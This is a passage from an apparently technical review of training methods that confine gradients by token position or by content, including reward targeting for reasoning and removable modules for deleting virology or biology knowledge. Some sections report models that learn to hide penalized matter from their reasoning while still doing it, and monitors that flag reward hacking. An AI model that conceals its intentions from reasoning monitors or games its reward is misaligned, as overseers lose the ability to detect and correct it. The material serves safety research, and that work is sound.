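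PrefillShare is designed to save computation when several specialized models work on the same long text. Ordinarily, each fine-tuned model has to process the text separately, because its altered weights produce different keys and values. With PrefillShare, the text is processed once and all the models use the same keys and values. In a test with four cooperating models, this doubled the number of requests the system could handle and cut the slowest response times by a factor of up to 4.5.

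The restriction had little effect on accuracy. Woo, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for mathematics, programming and software tool use. In all 12 comparisons, PrefillShare came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model scored 25.9% before training, 71.4% after training with PrefillShare and 71.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

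The opposite arrangement works almost as well. In *SUN* (Woo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), training changes only the copy that reads the prompt, while the copy that writes the response stays frozen. The loss is still on the response, so every gradient travels from the response through the cache to the prompt, along the path that response-only loss leaves open. The same 8-billion-parameter model reached 70.6% on GSM8K. Most results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, though some were worse, including a fall from 45.7% to 41.5% on a programming test.

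In the small example, the two copies correspond to separate versions of w for the instruction and the response:

| Training method | Gradient through the instruction | Gradient through the response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on both parts | 3 | 1 |
| Response-only loss | 1 | 1 |
| Response-only loss with h₁ detached | 0 | 1 |
| PrefillShare | 0 (weights frozen) | 1 |
| SUN | 1 | 0 (weights frozen) |

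In the first three rows, the two contributions add up because both parts use the same weight.

PrefillShare and SUN start from the same model, use the same mathematics data and reach almost the same score, yet they train weights that act on opposite sides of the boundary between instruction and response. So a skill doesn't have to be stored on one particular side. Ordinary fine-tuning appears to spread the change over both. When Woo, Seo and colleagues had an ordinarily fine-tuned model read the prompt and the unchanged base model write the answer, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.3% to 51.2%.

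Other methods block gradients at chosen positions to save memory. Training normally stores the intermediate values at every position for use in the backward pass. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (2025) leaves the forward pass unchanged but turns off gradients at all but a selected group of positions, so the program can discard the intermediate values at the others. *TokenSeek* (2026) does the same but chooses the positions separately for each example. Both methods still update weights that act at every position.

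### Parameters that act at only some positions

Activated LoRA also uses position to decide where new parameters act, but needs no second copy of the model. A standard LoRA adapter changes the weights for the whole conversation. If a developer switches the adapter on after a long exchange, the model has to read everything again to compute new keys and values. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, instead apply the adapter only from a chosen token onward. For the keys in an attention layer,

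$$K_t = \begin{cases} x_t W^K & \text{if } t < t_{\text{invoke}} \\ x_t (W^K + \Delta^K) & \text{if } t \ge t_{\text{invoke}} \end{cases}$$

where x_t is the vector that enters the layer at position t, W^K is the frozen matrix and Δ^K is the adapter's low-rank addition. Queries and values follow the same rule. Everything before the invocation point is identical to what the base model computes, so the adapter can use the base model's cache as it stands.

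This forward pass limits the gradients. In the small example, the adapter adds δ to the weight only at the response, so h₂ = (w + δ)x₂ + kh₁. The gradient for δ is x₂ = 1, the same as the gradient for w with h₁ detached. But here it is the true gradient, because h₁ doesn't depend on δ.

The invocation point is usually slightly before the response. A developer adds a short sequence of tokens there to call the adapter, such as a "certainty" role marker for an adapter that rates how likely an answer is to be right. The adapter is also active on these tokens, so it can process the input a little more before generating the response.

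Greenewald and colleagues timed adapters that check a base model's answer. On seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, Activated LoRA was two to seven times as fast as standard LoRA with 250-token prompts, and up to 35 times as fast with long prompts. These figures cover only the adapter's step. The whole process sped up less, because the base model still had to write the answer.

The accuracy comparison covered seven tasks on each of four models, using both standard LoRA and Activated LoRA. The median difference was zero, and the mean was 0.6 percentage points in favour of standard LoRA, but individual results varied widely. On a task with altered Hindi sentences, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% with standard LoRA and 35% with Activated LoRA. On a task that involved writing questions about social situations, it scored 52% with standard LoRA and 89% with Activated LoRA. The comparison rules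 out a large, consistent loss of accuracy with Activated LoRA, but the datasets were too small to show much about any single task.

In some cases Activated LoRA needed a higher rank, and so more parameters, to perform as well as a standard adapter. Activated LoRA has to use the base model's encoding of the earlier text. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that a standard adapter can change that encoding to prepare the information the response will need.

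Bitune, by Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, uses separate parameters to improve the reading of the instruction. Attention normally reaches only earlier tokens. This is necessary when writing, but the whole instruction is available before the model begins its answer. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2024), in *Bitune*, let the model read the instruction twice. The first reading goes from left to right, with one set of adapters. In the second, with another set, every token can also draw on later ones. The model then mixes the resulting keys and values:

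$$K = (1 - \alpha) K_{\text{causal}} + \alpha K_{\text{bidirectional}}$$

The mixing share α is learned separately for each block, and for keys and values. The model generates the answer as usual, using the adapters from the left-to-right reading. Those adapters work on both the instruction and the response, while the other set works only on the instruction, so the division by position is only partial.

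The adapters for the second reading are trained only by the loss on the answer, whose gradients reach them through attention. They never predict tokens. Predicting them would be useless because each position already has access to the next token.

Kopiczko and colleagues trained five models on about 10,000 conversations and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Bitune's average score was higher than standard LoRA's for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Gemma-7B to 4.0 for Gemma-2B. Doubling standard LoRA's rank to match Bitune's number of parameters did not eliminate the difference.

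Most of the improvement seems to come from processing the instruction in both directions. In one variant, a single set of adapters processed the instruction this way and also generated the answer. Another variant used a separate set for each task. Using separate sets raised the average from 47.9 to 48.9 on Gemma-2B but lowered it from 71.9 to 71.5 on Llama3-8B, so separating the parameters did not reliably help by itself.

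### Separating the reasoning from the final answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer, so a response itself has two parts. Developers read the reasoning for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. They may also want to penalize certain content in the final answer without training the model to hide it from its reasoning, but in ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty on the answer also affects the reasoning.

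Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and y the final answer. A model with parameters θ produces them with probabilities π_θ(z | x) and π_θ(y | x, z). Suppose the final answer earns a task reward R and incurs a penalty P. The gradient that raises the expected total is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - P)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right)\right]$$

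The symbol 𝔼 means an average over sampled responses. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term −P ∇log π_θ(z | x), which makes reasoning less likely if it led to a penalized answer. The penalty depends only on the answer, yet it trains the reasoning too. Reward targeting drops this term:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + (R - P)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

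Suppose the model produces two correct responses to a question, each with a task reward of 1. The first answer mentions a forbidden source and gets a penalty of 1, so the total rewards are 0 and 1. Training programs commonly subtract the average, here 0.5, which leaves −0.5 and +0.5. Ordinary training applies these values to every token in each response, so the reasoning behind the first answer also becomes less likely, perhaps because it also mentioned the source. Reward targeting uses only the task reward for the reasoning. Both responses have a task reward of 1, so the difference from the average is 0 and the reasoning stays as it was. The tokens of the final answers still receive −0.5 and +0.5.

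Reward targeting leaves a second connection in place, because the same weights write both parts. An update that makes the answer less likely to mention the source can have the same effect on the reasoning. To prevent this, a developer can use two models, one with parameters φ for the reasoning and one with parameters ψ for the answer. Combined with reward targeting, the gradients are

$$g_\varphi = \mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\varphi \log \pi_\varphi(z \mid x)\right], \qquad g_\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - P)\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

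The second model reads the reasoning with its own weights, so gradients that travel back through attention also stay within that model. Separate models and reward targeting each address a problem that the other doesn't. With two models but no reward targeting, the penalty for a bad answer would still apply to the reasoning before it.

In experiments on several tasks, penalizing only the final answer made models mention the penalized matter less often in their reasoning, and in some cases they still did what the penalty was meant to discourage. The two remedies reduced this effect, and combining them worked well on all but one task, where each remedy lowered performance and the two together lowered it severely. One possible reason for the drop, based on the formulas, is that the reasoning is no longer trained to help the model avoid the penalty, so the part that writes the answer must do so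 alone.

### What the chat template can label

All of these methods get their labels from the format of the conversation, so they need no extra labeling. If the format also marks where the model's reasoning ends, a program can find that boundary the same way. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes a single setting, `assistant_only_loss=True`, that restricts the loss to responses.

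The labels are exact as long as the software applies the template correctly. According to a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, the setting needs data in the right conversational format and a template with special markers around the assistant's text, and it is unsupported for models that handle images as well as text. A developer can check the labels by converting the tokens with weight 1 back into text and reading a few examples.

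Instruction and response labels don't indicate a text's subject. When a user pastes in a virology paper and asks for a summary, for example, both the instruction and the response are about virology. Response-only loss and detached prompts let text on any subject update the same weights. PrefillShare, SUN, Activated LoRA and Bitune add or set apart parameters that a developer could delete, but these parameters hold whatever the model learned from the fine-tuning data, on every subject. Deleting an Activated LoRA adapter restores the base model, including all the virology it learned in pretraining.

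## Choosing between content and position at each stage of training

A single expression covers most of the methods so far. Divide the parameters into groups, such as a region reserved for virology and everything else. The gradient that the optimizer receives for group p is

$$g_p = \sum_t m(t)\,\alpha(p, c_t)\,\nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_t$$

where ℓₜ is the loss on token t and cₜ is its content label, for example "virology" or "other". The label can describe the token alone, the document around it or a whole conversation. Position sets m, a single number per token. Content sets α, which has a separate value for each parameter group. Since m is the same for every group, a position mask can weaken or cancel a token's effect on the model but can't direct it to one region.

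In ordinary pretraining, m and α are always 1. Response-only loss sets m to 0 on instruction tokens and leaves α at 1. Gradient routing with parameter masks leaves m at 1 and sets α to 0 for the general parameters on virology tokens. Setting α to 0 for every parameter group on those tokens is a form of data filtering, because the model never learns to predict them.

Activation masks don't fit the expression, because they also alter the gradients of parameters outside the masked region. Adapters that act only at some positions are another exception. In SUN, for example, the loss is on the response but the trained weights act only on the prompt. What matters there is where the model uses a parameter, not which token's loss trains it. To include such adapters, one can split each token's gradient by the position s at which the model used the parameters:

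$$\nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_t = \sum_{s<t} G_p(t,s)$$

The term G is zero at every position where the adapter is off, so position can select parameters, though still without regard to subject.

### One article and two chats

Suppose a model has a general region R and a removable region F. Under content routing, virology tokens update only F and all other tokens update only R. (Real systems are often less strict, and let text without a confident label update both.) The training data includes three records:

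- An article on viruses, with 1,000 tokens, all of them virology.
- A chat in which the user pastes a 300-token virology abstract and asks, in 20 tokens, whether it is short enough for a newsletter. The assistant replies in 15 tokens that it is too long.
- A chat in which the user asks, in 12 tokens, for a paragraph on any topic in science. The assistant writes 200 tokens on how influenza viruses copy themselves.

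| Record | Response-only loss | Content routing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | No response to select, so in practice all 1,000 tokens update R and F | 1,000 tokens update F | 1,000 tokens update F |
| Virology in the instruction | 15 tokens update R and F | 300 tokens update F, 35 update R | 15 tokens update R |
| Virology in the response | 200 tokens update R and F | 200 tokens update F, 12 update R | 200 tokens update F |

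With response-only loss, the article and the influenza paragraph both train R, so deleting F later would leave much of that virology in the model. Adding content routing makes both train F instead. Restricting the loss to responses is still useful alongside routing, because the model is no longer trained to write the users' questions.

The chat with the pasted abstract is more complicated than its row shows. The 15 reply tokens send gradients back through the abstract, which can change how R processes virology text. This hardly matters when the reply is a remark about length. It would matter more if the user had asked whether the mutation in the abstract makes the virus more transmissible and the assistant had answered "Yes". A classifier that labels single tokens would probably mark "Yes" as ordinary text, so R would be trained to read virology well enough to answer. Labelling the whole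 conversation as virology avoids this, but it also sends the conversation's ordinary sentences to F.

A pretraining experiment suggests that a model can learn from text even when the loss skips it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models by labelling individual tokens as medical or not. One version masked the loss on medical tokens but left them in the input as context, while another also replaced them with a placeholder. They then trained the models on medical text to see how fast the knowledge came back. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed about four times as much medical text as the model that had seen the tokens in context to catch up with an unfiltered model. A response-only loss treats virology in user messages much as the first version treated medical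 tokens, because the model sees the text but isn't trained to predict it.

### Reasons to route bioweapons text by content

The most obvious reason is that position labels are scarce in pretraining, because most of the text isn't formatted as instructions and responses. Developers could format some of it that way. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out that typical pretraining data includes question-and-answer threads from Stack Exchange, and a developer could mark the questions and answers in these. Some developers also mix instruction datasets into the later part of pretraining.

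Adding more documents with a question-and-answer boundary wouldn't help much, because the same knowledge occurs on both sides of it. One forum user might ask why a certain virus infects lung cells and get an answer that names a receptor. Another might name the receptor in the question and ask what follows from it. A position mask would treat the two mentions differently, although a model could learn the same fact from either. Masking by position would match masking by content only if one side of the boundary contained all the virology in the dataset and nothing else. A developer could build such a dataset, but would first have to sort the text by subject.

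A position mask also lets every response change every parameter. This seems the most decisive argument because it follows from the expression, in which m has no index for the parameter group. An adapter that acts only on responses protects the base model, but deleting it would remove the new conversational skills along with the virology.

The last argument is that fine-tuning comes after the model has learned the knowledge. An and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 52,000 instruction-response pairs and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Llama's average score fell from 59.9 to 56.2, and Gemma's fell from 64.9 to 60.5. So this fine-tuning did not supply the knowledge the benchmarks measure, and a mask applied during it could not have kept that knowledge out. Rathi and Radford's results are consistent with this. After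 they trained their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, the models still scored around chance on two medical exams.

But the argument is about typical fine-tuning data, and a model can learn new things late. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, added a tool-use module to an already chat-trained model using only supervised fine-tuning, and its score for calling software tools rose from 25.3 to 46.4. Fine-tuning can also teach virology, given enough virology text. For one of their comparisons, Roland and colleagues pretrained a base model without sensitive subjects, then trained adapters on those subjects. The timing argument therefore counts against any restriction that starts after the model has learned the material, including one based on content. If an ordinary base model has already learned virology,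 routing the virology chats in fine-tuning confines only what those chats add.

Content labels require someone to decide what counts as virology, and a classifier that applies the decision costs money to run and makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford note that even a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security, depending on the context. Position labels are free and exact, but they cannot replace content labels because they do not identify what the text is about.

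### When position is the better choice

Position is the right property to use when the target is a role, such as the user. Suppose a developer doesn't want a chat model to imitate users, and a user writes "I've had a headache since Tuesday and I'm getting worried". Training with a loss on that message makes the model more likely to write such sentences itself. A subject classifier would label the message as health, but it would give the assistant's advice about headaches the same label. The chat template marks who wrote each message, so it separates the two exactly without extra labeling.

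The same holds for the output of software tools. When the assistant looks up the weather, the forecast comes from a program, and computing a loss on it would train the model to make up forecasts instead of waiting for them. If the assistant then repeats the forecast in its answer, the loss is appropriate there, even though the words may be the same.

An and colleagues also trained models on responses alone, with no instructions in the input, and then gave them ordinary instructions. Human evaluators rated 84% of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter model acceptable, and 90% of those from a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training sets. In direct comparisons, an automatic judge still preferred models that had been trained with the instructions, and those models met more of the detailed requirements in a prompt. Pairing instructions with responses therefore teaches the model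 something, but most of the change from a text predictor to an assistant seems to come from learning what replies in the assistant's role look like, and position labels mark exactly the tokens in those replies.

Response-only loss also has limits. A base model has read many forum posts and can write a convincing user message before any fine-tuning. Response-only loss gives the model no further practice at this, but it doesn't remove the ability. Leaving user messages out of the loss can also lower performance, since some loss on instructions raised benchmark scores in experiments by Shi and Chatterjee and their colleagues.

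In reinforcement learning, the objective itself restricts the loss to the model's own tokens. The gradient has no term for the probability of the prompt, because changing the weights doesn't change which prompts the dataset supplies. A loss on the prompt would be a separate objective.

### The options at each stage

The available labels differ across five stages of training. The last stage is distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs.

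| Stage | Labels available | Usual restriction | Also possible | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Source and subject of each document, or a classifier's score for each token | None, or filtering by content | Routing by content | Position: most text has no roles |
| Further pretraining | The same, often with a separate dataset for each subject | None | Routing new knowledge to new modules | Position: few roles. Content: older knowledge is already spread through the model |
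| Supervised fine-tuning | Roles, and the subject of each conversation | Response-only loss | Response-only loss combined with routing by content | Content: older knowledge again, and shared parameters that may have to change |
| Reinforcement learning | Roles, and a monitor's verdict on each finished response | Loss on the model's own tokens | The same loss combined with routing by verdict | Content: no label until the model has responded |
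| Distillation | Roles if the teacher wrote chats, and the subject or behaviour in each text | Loss on the teacher's tokens | Routing by content | Position: no roles in plain documents. Content: a target can mix wanted and unwanted words |

In pretraining, a developer who has content labels can use them to filter or to route. Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens, which means α is 0 for every parameter group on those tokens, and showed that labeling single tokens is practical at this stage. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with their token filter had a lower loss on biology, which they wanted to keep, than models trained with a filter that dropped whole documents. Routing needs the same labels but lets one region of the model learn from the labeled text, so it suits a developer who wants two versions of the model. GRAM, Roland and colleagues' system of removable modules,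 routes several subjects in one training run.

Further pretraining offers the same kinds of label, but the model's weights already hold knowledge from earlier training. New modules can store what the model learns from the new text. Morrison and colleagues froze all the shared layers at this stage, including attention, and trained only new MLP modules for mathematics and programming. Their model had already seen some mathematics and code, and what it had learned from them stayed in the older weights. This doesn't matter when adding a skill, but it means that deleting a module removes only the more recent knowledge. A developer who wants to be able to remove the whole subject has to keep it out of the earlier stage, as Roland and colleagues did for their adapters.

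The same freezing failed in fine-tuning. Morrison and colleagues' tool-use module scored 46.4 when they trained the token embeddings and output layer, but only 20.3 when they froze them, close to the 19.6 scored without any tool-use training. The data marked function calls with new special tokens, which the frozen layers could not learn. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, reward stayed flat when they froze the shared layers. They think that pretraining mostly updates knowledge, which MLP layers can hold, while later stages change broader behaviour, including patterns of attention.

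*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reports successful training with the whole base model frozen, which suggests that routing can work after pretraining even though it also restricts which parameters may change. Its method, GRAFT, trains only small adapters added to every MLP layer, and the largest model trained this way by reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters. The starting points may explain why the results differ. That model had already had chat training and some fine-tuning on the task's format, while Morrison and colleagues built their new modules from a base model without chat training. Frozen shared layers may hinder training less once a model has learned the format, though no experiment here varies that factor alone.

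GRAFT combines the two kinds of label. It computes the loss only on the tokens of the model's response, which sets m. A monitor then reads the finished response and flags signs of reward hacking. The flag sets α for the whole response, so α depends on what the model did rather than on the topic of the text.

Distillation resembles fine-tuning if the student is already trained, and pretraining if it starts from random weights. GRAFT's supervised version started with a trained 32-billion-parameter model, trained it further on coding transcripts from stronger models, and routed the transcripts labelled as hacking to a removable adapter. A student that starts from random weights learns everything anew, so the developer can choose again which parameters learn each subject. Rathi and Radford cite work in which a randomly initialized student, distilled from a teacher that had undergone unlearning,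 matched a model trained only on harmless data.

Some distillation uses the teacher's full probabilities in place of its chosen words, and this makes labelling harder. After "The outbreak was caused by", a teacher might give 40% to "a" and 30% to "influenza". With teacher probabilities q and student probabilities p, the loss at that position is

$$\ell_t = -\sum_{v \in V_F} q_t(v)\log p_t(v) \; - \sum_{v \in V_R} q_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

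where V_F contains the virology words in the vocabulary and V_R the rest. A developer could route the two sums to different regions, at the cost of a separate backward pass for each. The separation would still be incomplete. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "influenza" lowers that of every other word, and F would learn part of that too.

Developers mostly use gradient routing in pretraining and restrict gradients by position in fine-tuning, but both methods can be used at either stage. GRAFT routes by content in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and Cloud and colleagues had already routed by content in 2024 when training a small grid-walking agent. Restrictions by position don't require a chat template, and Rofin and colleagues blocked gradients between positions in models that they trained from scratch. At any stage, a developer needs a label for the property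 in question. Removing a capability also requires that the model has not already learned it elsewhere.

### Chat training for a model with removable modules

A model pretrained with a virology module still needs further training to become an assistant, and it is unclear how to do this without undoing the separation. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question and do not know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen or erode the separation.

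One option is to fine-tune as usual, with every module on and the loss computed only on responses. Any response about viruses would then update the shared core. The core could also come to depend on the modules for ordinary conversation, so deleting one might damage the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

Alternatively, a developer could turn the modules off, fine-tune the core on chats without virology, and then turn the modules back on. The core would learn nothing about viruses from these chats. Research on filtered models is encouraging for this plan, because a core without its virology module resembles a model that never saw virology. Rathi and Radford took models whose training data had been filtered for medicine, gave them chat training, and then trained them to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused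 medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. A model trained with whole documents filtered out did worse, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones.

They suggest, however, that the filtered model learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, and refuses when the tokens are unfamiliar. If so, attaching the virology module makes virology familiar again, and refusals learned without it might not carry over. A vaccine laboratory might want that result, but a developer would want to choose it deliberately. The module was also trained with the core as it was before chat training, so it may work less well with the changed core.

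The combined expression suggests a third procedure, in which the chat template sets m, so that only responses count, and the subject of the conversation sets α, so that ordinary chats train the core and virology chats train only the module. The model would learn the chat format from ordinary conversations first, which should avoid the failure that Morrison and colleagues saw with frozen token vectors. Virology chats alone would probably be poor training data for the module. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics module only on mathematics, the model scored 15.7 for general chat, compared with 40.9 when they mixed in general conversations. But if general conversations update the module, it will hold more than virology, and deleting it will do more damage to the model's other abilities.

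Morrison and colleagues' system offers partial evidence that modules can survive chat training. They trained four modules separately, unfroze shared layers where a stage required it, averaged the shared layers that had diverged, and combined everything in one model. On each module's subject, the combined model scored within one point of the separate model for that subject. They did not test removing a module, and the averaging would make removal harder, because whatever the shared layers learned while a module was training would remain in the combined model after that module was deleted.

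Virology chats may also be unnecessary. An and colleagues' models followed instructions after training on responses alone, in one case on only 1,000 of them, which suggests that pretraining had already taught them most of what they needed to handle requests. If the same is true of modular models, a core trained on ordinary chats might be able to use its virology module in conversation without being trained to do so. A developer could test this by applying the three procedures to copies of one pretrained model and measuring each copy's performance on virology and general conversation with the module on and off.

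## Training a language model with removable knowledge

Researchers have published three main procedures for pretraining a language model with a region that a developer can delete later: Expand, Route, Ablate (2024); SGTM (2025); and GRAM (2026). For each, the developer chooses the region's size, which layers it spans and how much the other weights may learn from forget data. Each procedure has a different way of keeping the model usable after the developer deletes the region.

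### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues tested the first procedure on a model with 28 million parameters and eight blocks, which they trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. Their forget data was every story that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the training data.

In the first step, Expand, the developer adds neurons with random starting weights to some MLP layers. Cloud and colleagues added 64 to each of the first five layers.

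In the second step, Route, the developer trains the enlarged network from scratch on all the stories. Retain stories update every weight as usual. On forget stories the added neurons also learn as usual, but the program multiplies the gradient at the original neurons of those five layers by a factor that depends on the token. Cloud and colleagues set this factor by comparing how often the token occurs in forget stories and in retain stories:

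| Token | Per 10,000 tokens of forget stories | Per 10,000 tokens of retain stories | Factor at the original neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| " tree" | 99.5 | 0.0 | −0.75 |
| " bird" | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.27 |
| " bear" | 10.9 | 3.8 | 0.68 |
| " mom" | 23.4 | 38.2 | 0.99 |

Because the factor for " tree" is negative, each occurrence trains the original neurons to predict it less well, and the added neurons have to compensate.

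The third step, Ablate, deletes the added neurons. The original neurons adapted to their presence during training, so the deletion also worsens the model's performance on retain stories. To repair this, Cloud and colleagues briefly trained the model on 64 random retain stories and kept the version with the lowest loss on them, usually reached within two training steps.

A control run repeated the whole procedure without routing. Deleting the added neurons in that run had almost no effect, so the routing had given those neurons their role in predicting the forget stories.

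The repair did not fully restore the model's performance on retain stories, and the damage grew with the number of forget stories that the researchers had routed. In a version trained on more stories, the ablated model continued an opening about a kind girl named Lily with "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing noun was probably "tree". Given an opening about a big oak tree, it produced near nonsense. A model trained only on retain stories continued the same opening fluently, making the oak tree a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread.

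So the ablated model differed from a model that had never learned about trees. Cloud and colleagues suspect that during training, the original neurons push down the probability of routed tokens while the added neurons push it up. Deleting the added neurons would then leave the original ones still pushing it down. They worried that this effect, rather than a real separation of knowledge, explained the higher loss on forget stories. Preliminary measurements suggest otherwise. Compared with the model trained only on retain stories, the ablated model had a higher loss on the unrouted tokens in forget stories and a lower loss on the routed ones.

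The procedure is also hard to tune, because the results depend heavily on which data a developer routes, where in the model they route it and how strong the masks are. When Cloud and colleagues tried a similar approach with virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, ablation again hurt performance on ordinary text enough that the model needed repair.

### SGTM

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves attention heads and MLP units in every block of the existing network instead of adding neurons. Training with SGTM also prepares the model for ablation, so the model needs no repair afterwards.

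The developer first sorts the training text into three groups, and the program handles each one differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Reserved region learns | Other weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Normal | Gradients of the other weights set to zero | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled text | Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Confident retain data | Reserved region set to zero | Normal | No | Yes |

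The training in the last row replaces the repair, because the other weights are trained to work without the reserved region. A modest share of the text is enough. Shilov and colleagues used 25% of the retain data in one experiment and 10% in another, and treated the rest as unlabelled. Any text whose subject is in doubt also belongs in the unlabelled group. Forget data that ends up there can update the whole network, although absorption draws much of what the model learns from it into the reserved region.

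In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation, with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. In each of the model's 12 blocks, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units for Spanish. They trained the table of token vectors on text in both languages, because many tokens occur only in the Spanish text.

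With 99% of the Spanish stories labelled, the ablated model's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. Its loss on English was slightly higher than that of a model trained on filtered data, which had reached the same loss about 80% of the way through training. SGTM gave a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish than the 2024 method at every level of labelling tested.

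An ablated model can have a very high loss merely because it assigns almost no probability to Spanish words. To remove this part of the effect before measuring the loss, Shilov and colleagues trained a small correction to each model's output, with one adjustable number per token in the vocabulary.

The second experiment was closer to real use. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology in each of the model's 16 blocks. They compared SGTM with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The filtered models trained on the remaining articles for the same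 number of steps as the other models.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 40% means that an ordinary model trained on all the articles could reach the same loss with 40% less computation. A good result is a high penalty on biology and a low penalty on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
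|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because filtering freed training steps for additional general articles. SGTM has a small penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues report as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter did and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. The weak filter left slightly more biology than SGTM, but it preserved medicine, chemistry, environment and general knowledge better, the first three by a wide margin. Shilov and colleagues base their case for SGTM on a comparison at equal loss on the retained subjects, where SGTM always had the highest loss on biology, but this compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in their training. If a 95% penalty on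 biology is enough for a developer, the weak filter looks like the better choice in this experiment. SGTM makes sense if the remaining biology matters, since much of it presumably comes from articles filed under other subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that it could matter in larger models, which can learn a lot from a few examples that a filter misses. They found much the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

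A developer who wants to give vetted users the full model faces another problem. Before ablation, the SGTM model in the table had a penalty of 85% on biology, meaning an ordinary model would have matched it on biology after 15% of the training. Only the small reserved region could learn from biology articles, so the model never became good at the subject.

Shilov and colleagues got better results with looser settings. They enlarged the region to 256 MLP units per block and let biology articles update the token vectors and the MLP down-projections. The penalty on biology before ablation fell to 30%, and other subjects were close to the ordinary model's level. After ablation, the biology penalty was 88%, compared with 95% from filtering. They changed several settings together, including the share of confident retain data, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from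 the larger region and how much from the weaker masks.

### GRAM

GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) extends the approach to several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues gave every MLP layer a core and removable modules. In their main experiments, each module was a tenth as wide as the core, a much larger proportion than the 64 of 4,096 units that SGTM reserved. All the attention layers and token vectors belong to the core.

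The exact form of the modules seems to matter little. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues got similar results using LoRA adapters instead of small MLPs, as long as they trained the adapters by the same rules.

Those rules have two main settings. The first is how often the core also learns from a batch on a sensitive subject. At 0.3, it learns from three in ten of these batches. The second is the probability that, on a batch of general text, the program switches on one random module and trains it together with the core. On the remaining general batches, all the modules are off. Because the core is trained both alone and with a module attached, a developer can delete modules without having to repair the model afterward.

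#### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure their results with a compute ratio, which closely resembles SGTM's compute penalty but runs the other way. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls over time. For another model M and a subject D, they then find the point at which the ordinary model had the same loss:

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{s_D\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{s_D\big(\ell(M_0, D)\big)}$$

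Here M₀ is the ordinary model at the end of training, ℓ(M, D) is the loss of model M on subject D, and s_D converts a loss into the training step at which the ordinary model reached it, using a smooth curve fitted to that model's progress. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology is 2.8 at step 4,000. Any model with a loss of 2.8 on virology then has a compute ratio of 0.4. A model with a ratio of 1 does as well as the ordinary model, and a model with a higher ratio does better. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 on general text and on the subjects the developer keeps, and 0 on the subjects the developer deletes.

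#### Results on children's stories

The smallest test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order, including alien encounters and bygone eras, and treated the other 44 as general text. The model had 26 million parameters. Its core had 1,856 hidden units per layer and each module had 192, so the core and one module together were as wide as an MLP layer in the ordinary model.

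For comparison, they trained five filtered models from scratch, one on general stories alone and four on general stories plus one topic. They also trained a model on general stories alone and then added a LoRA adapter for each topic. The table shows compute ratios averaged over the five settings, in which the developer keeps one of the four topics or none.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Deleted topics |
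|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
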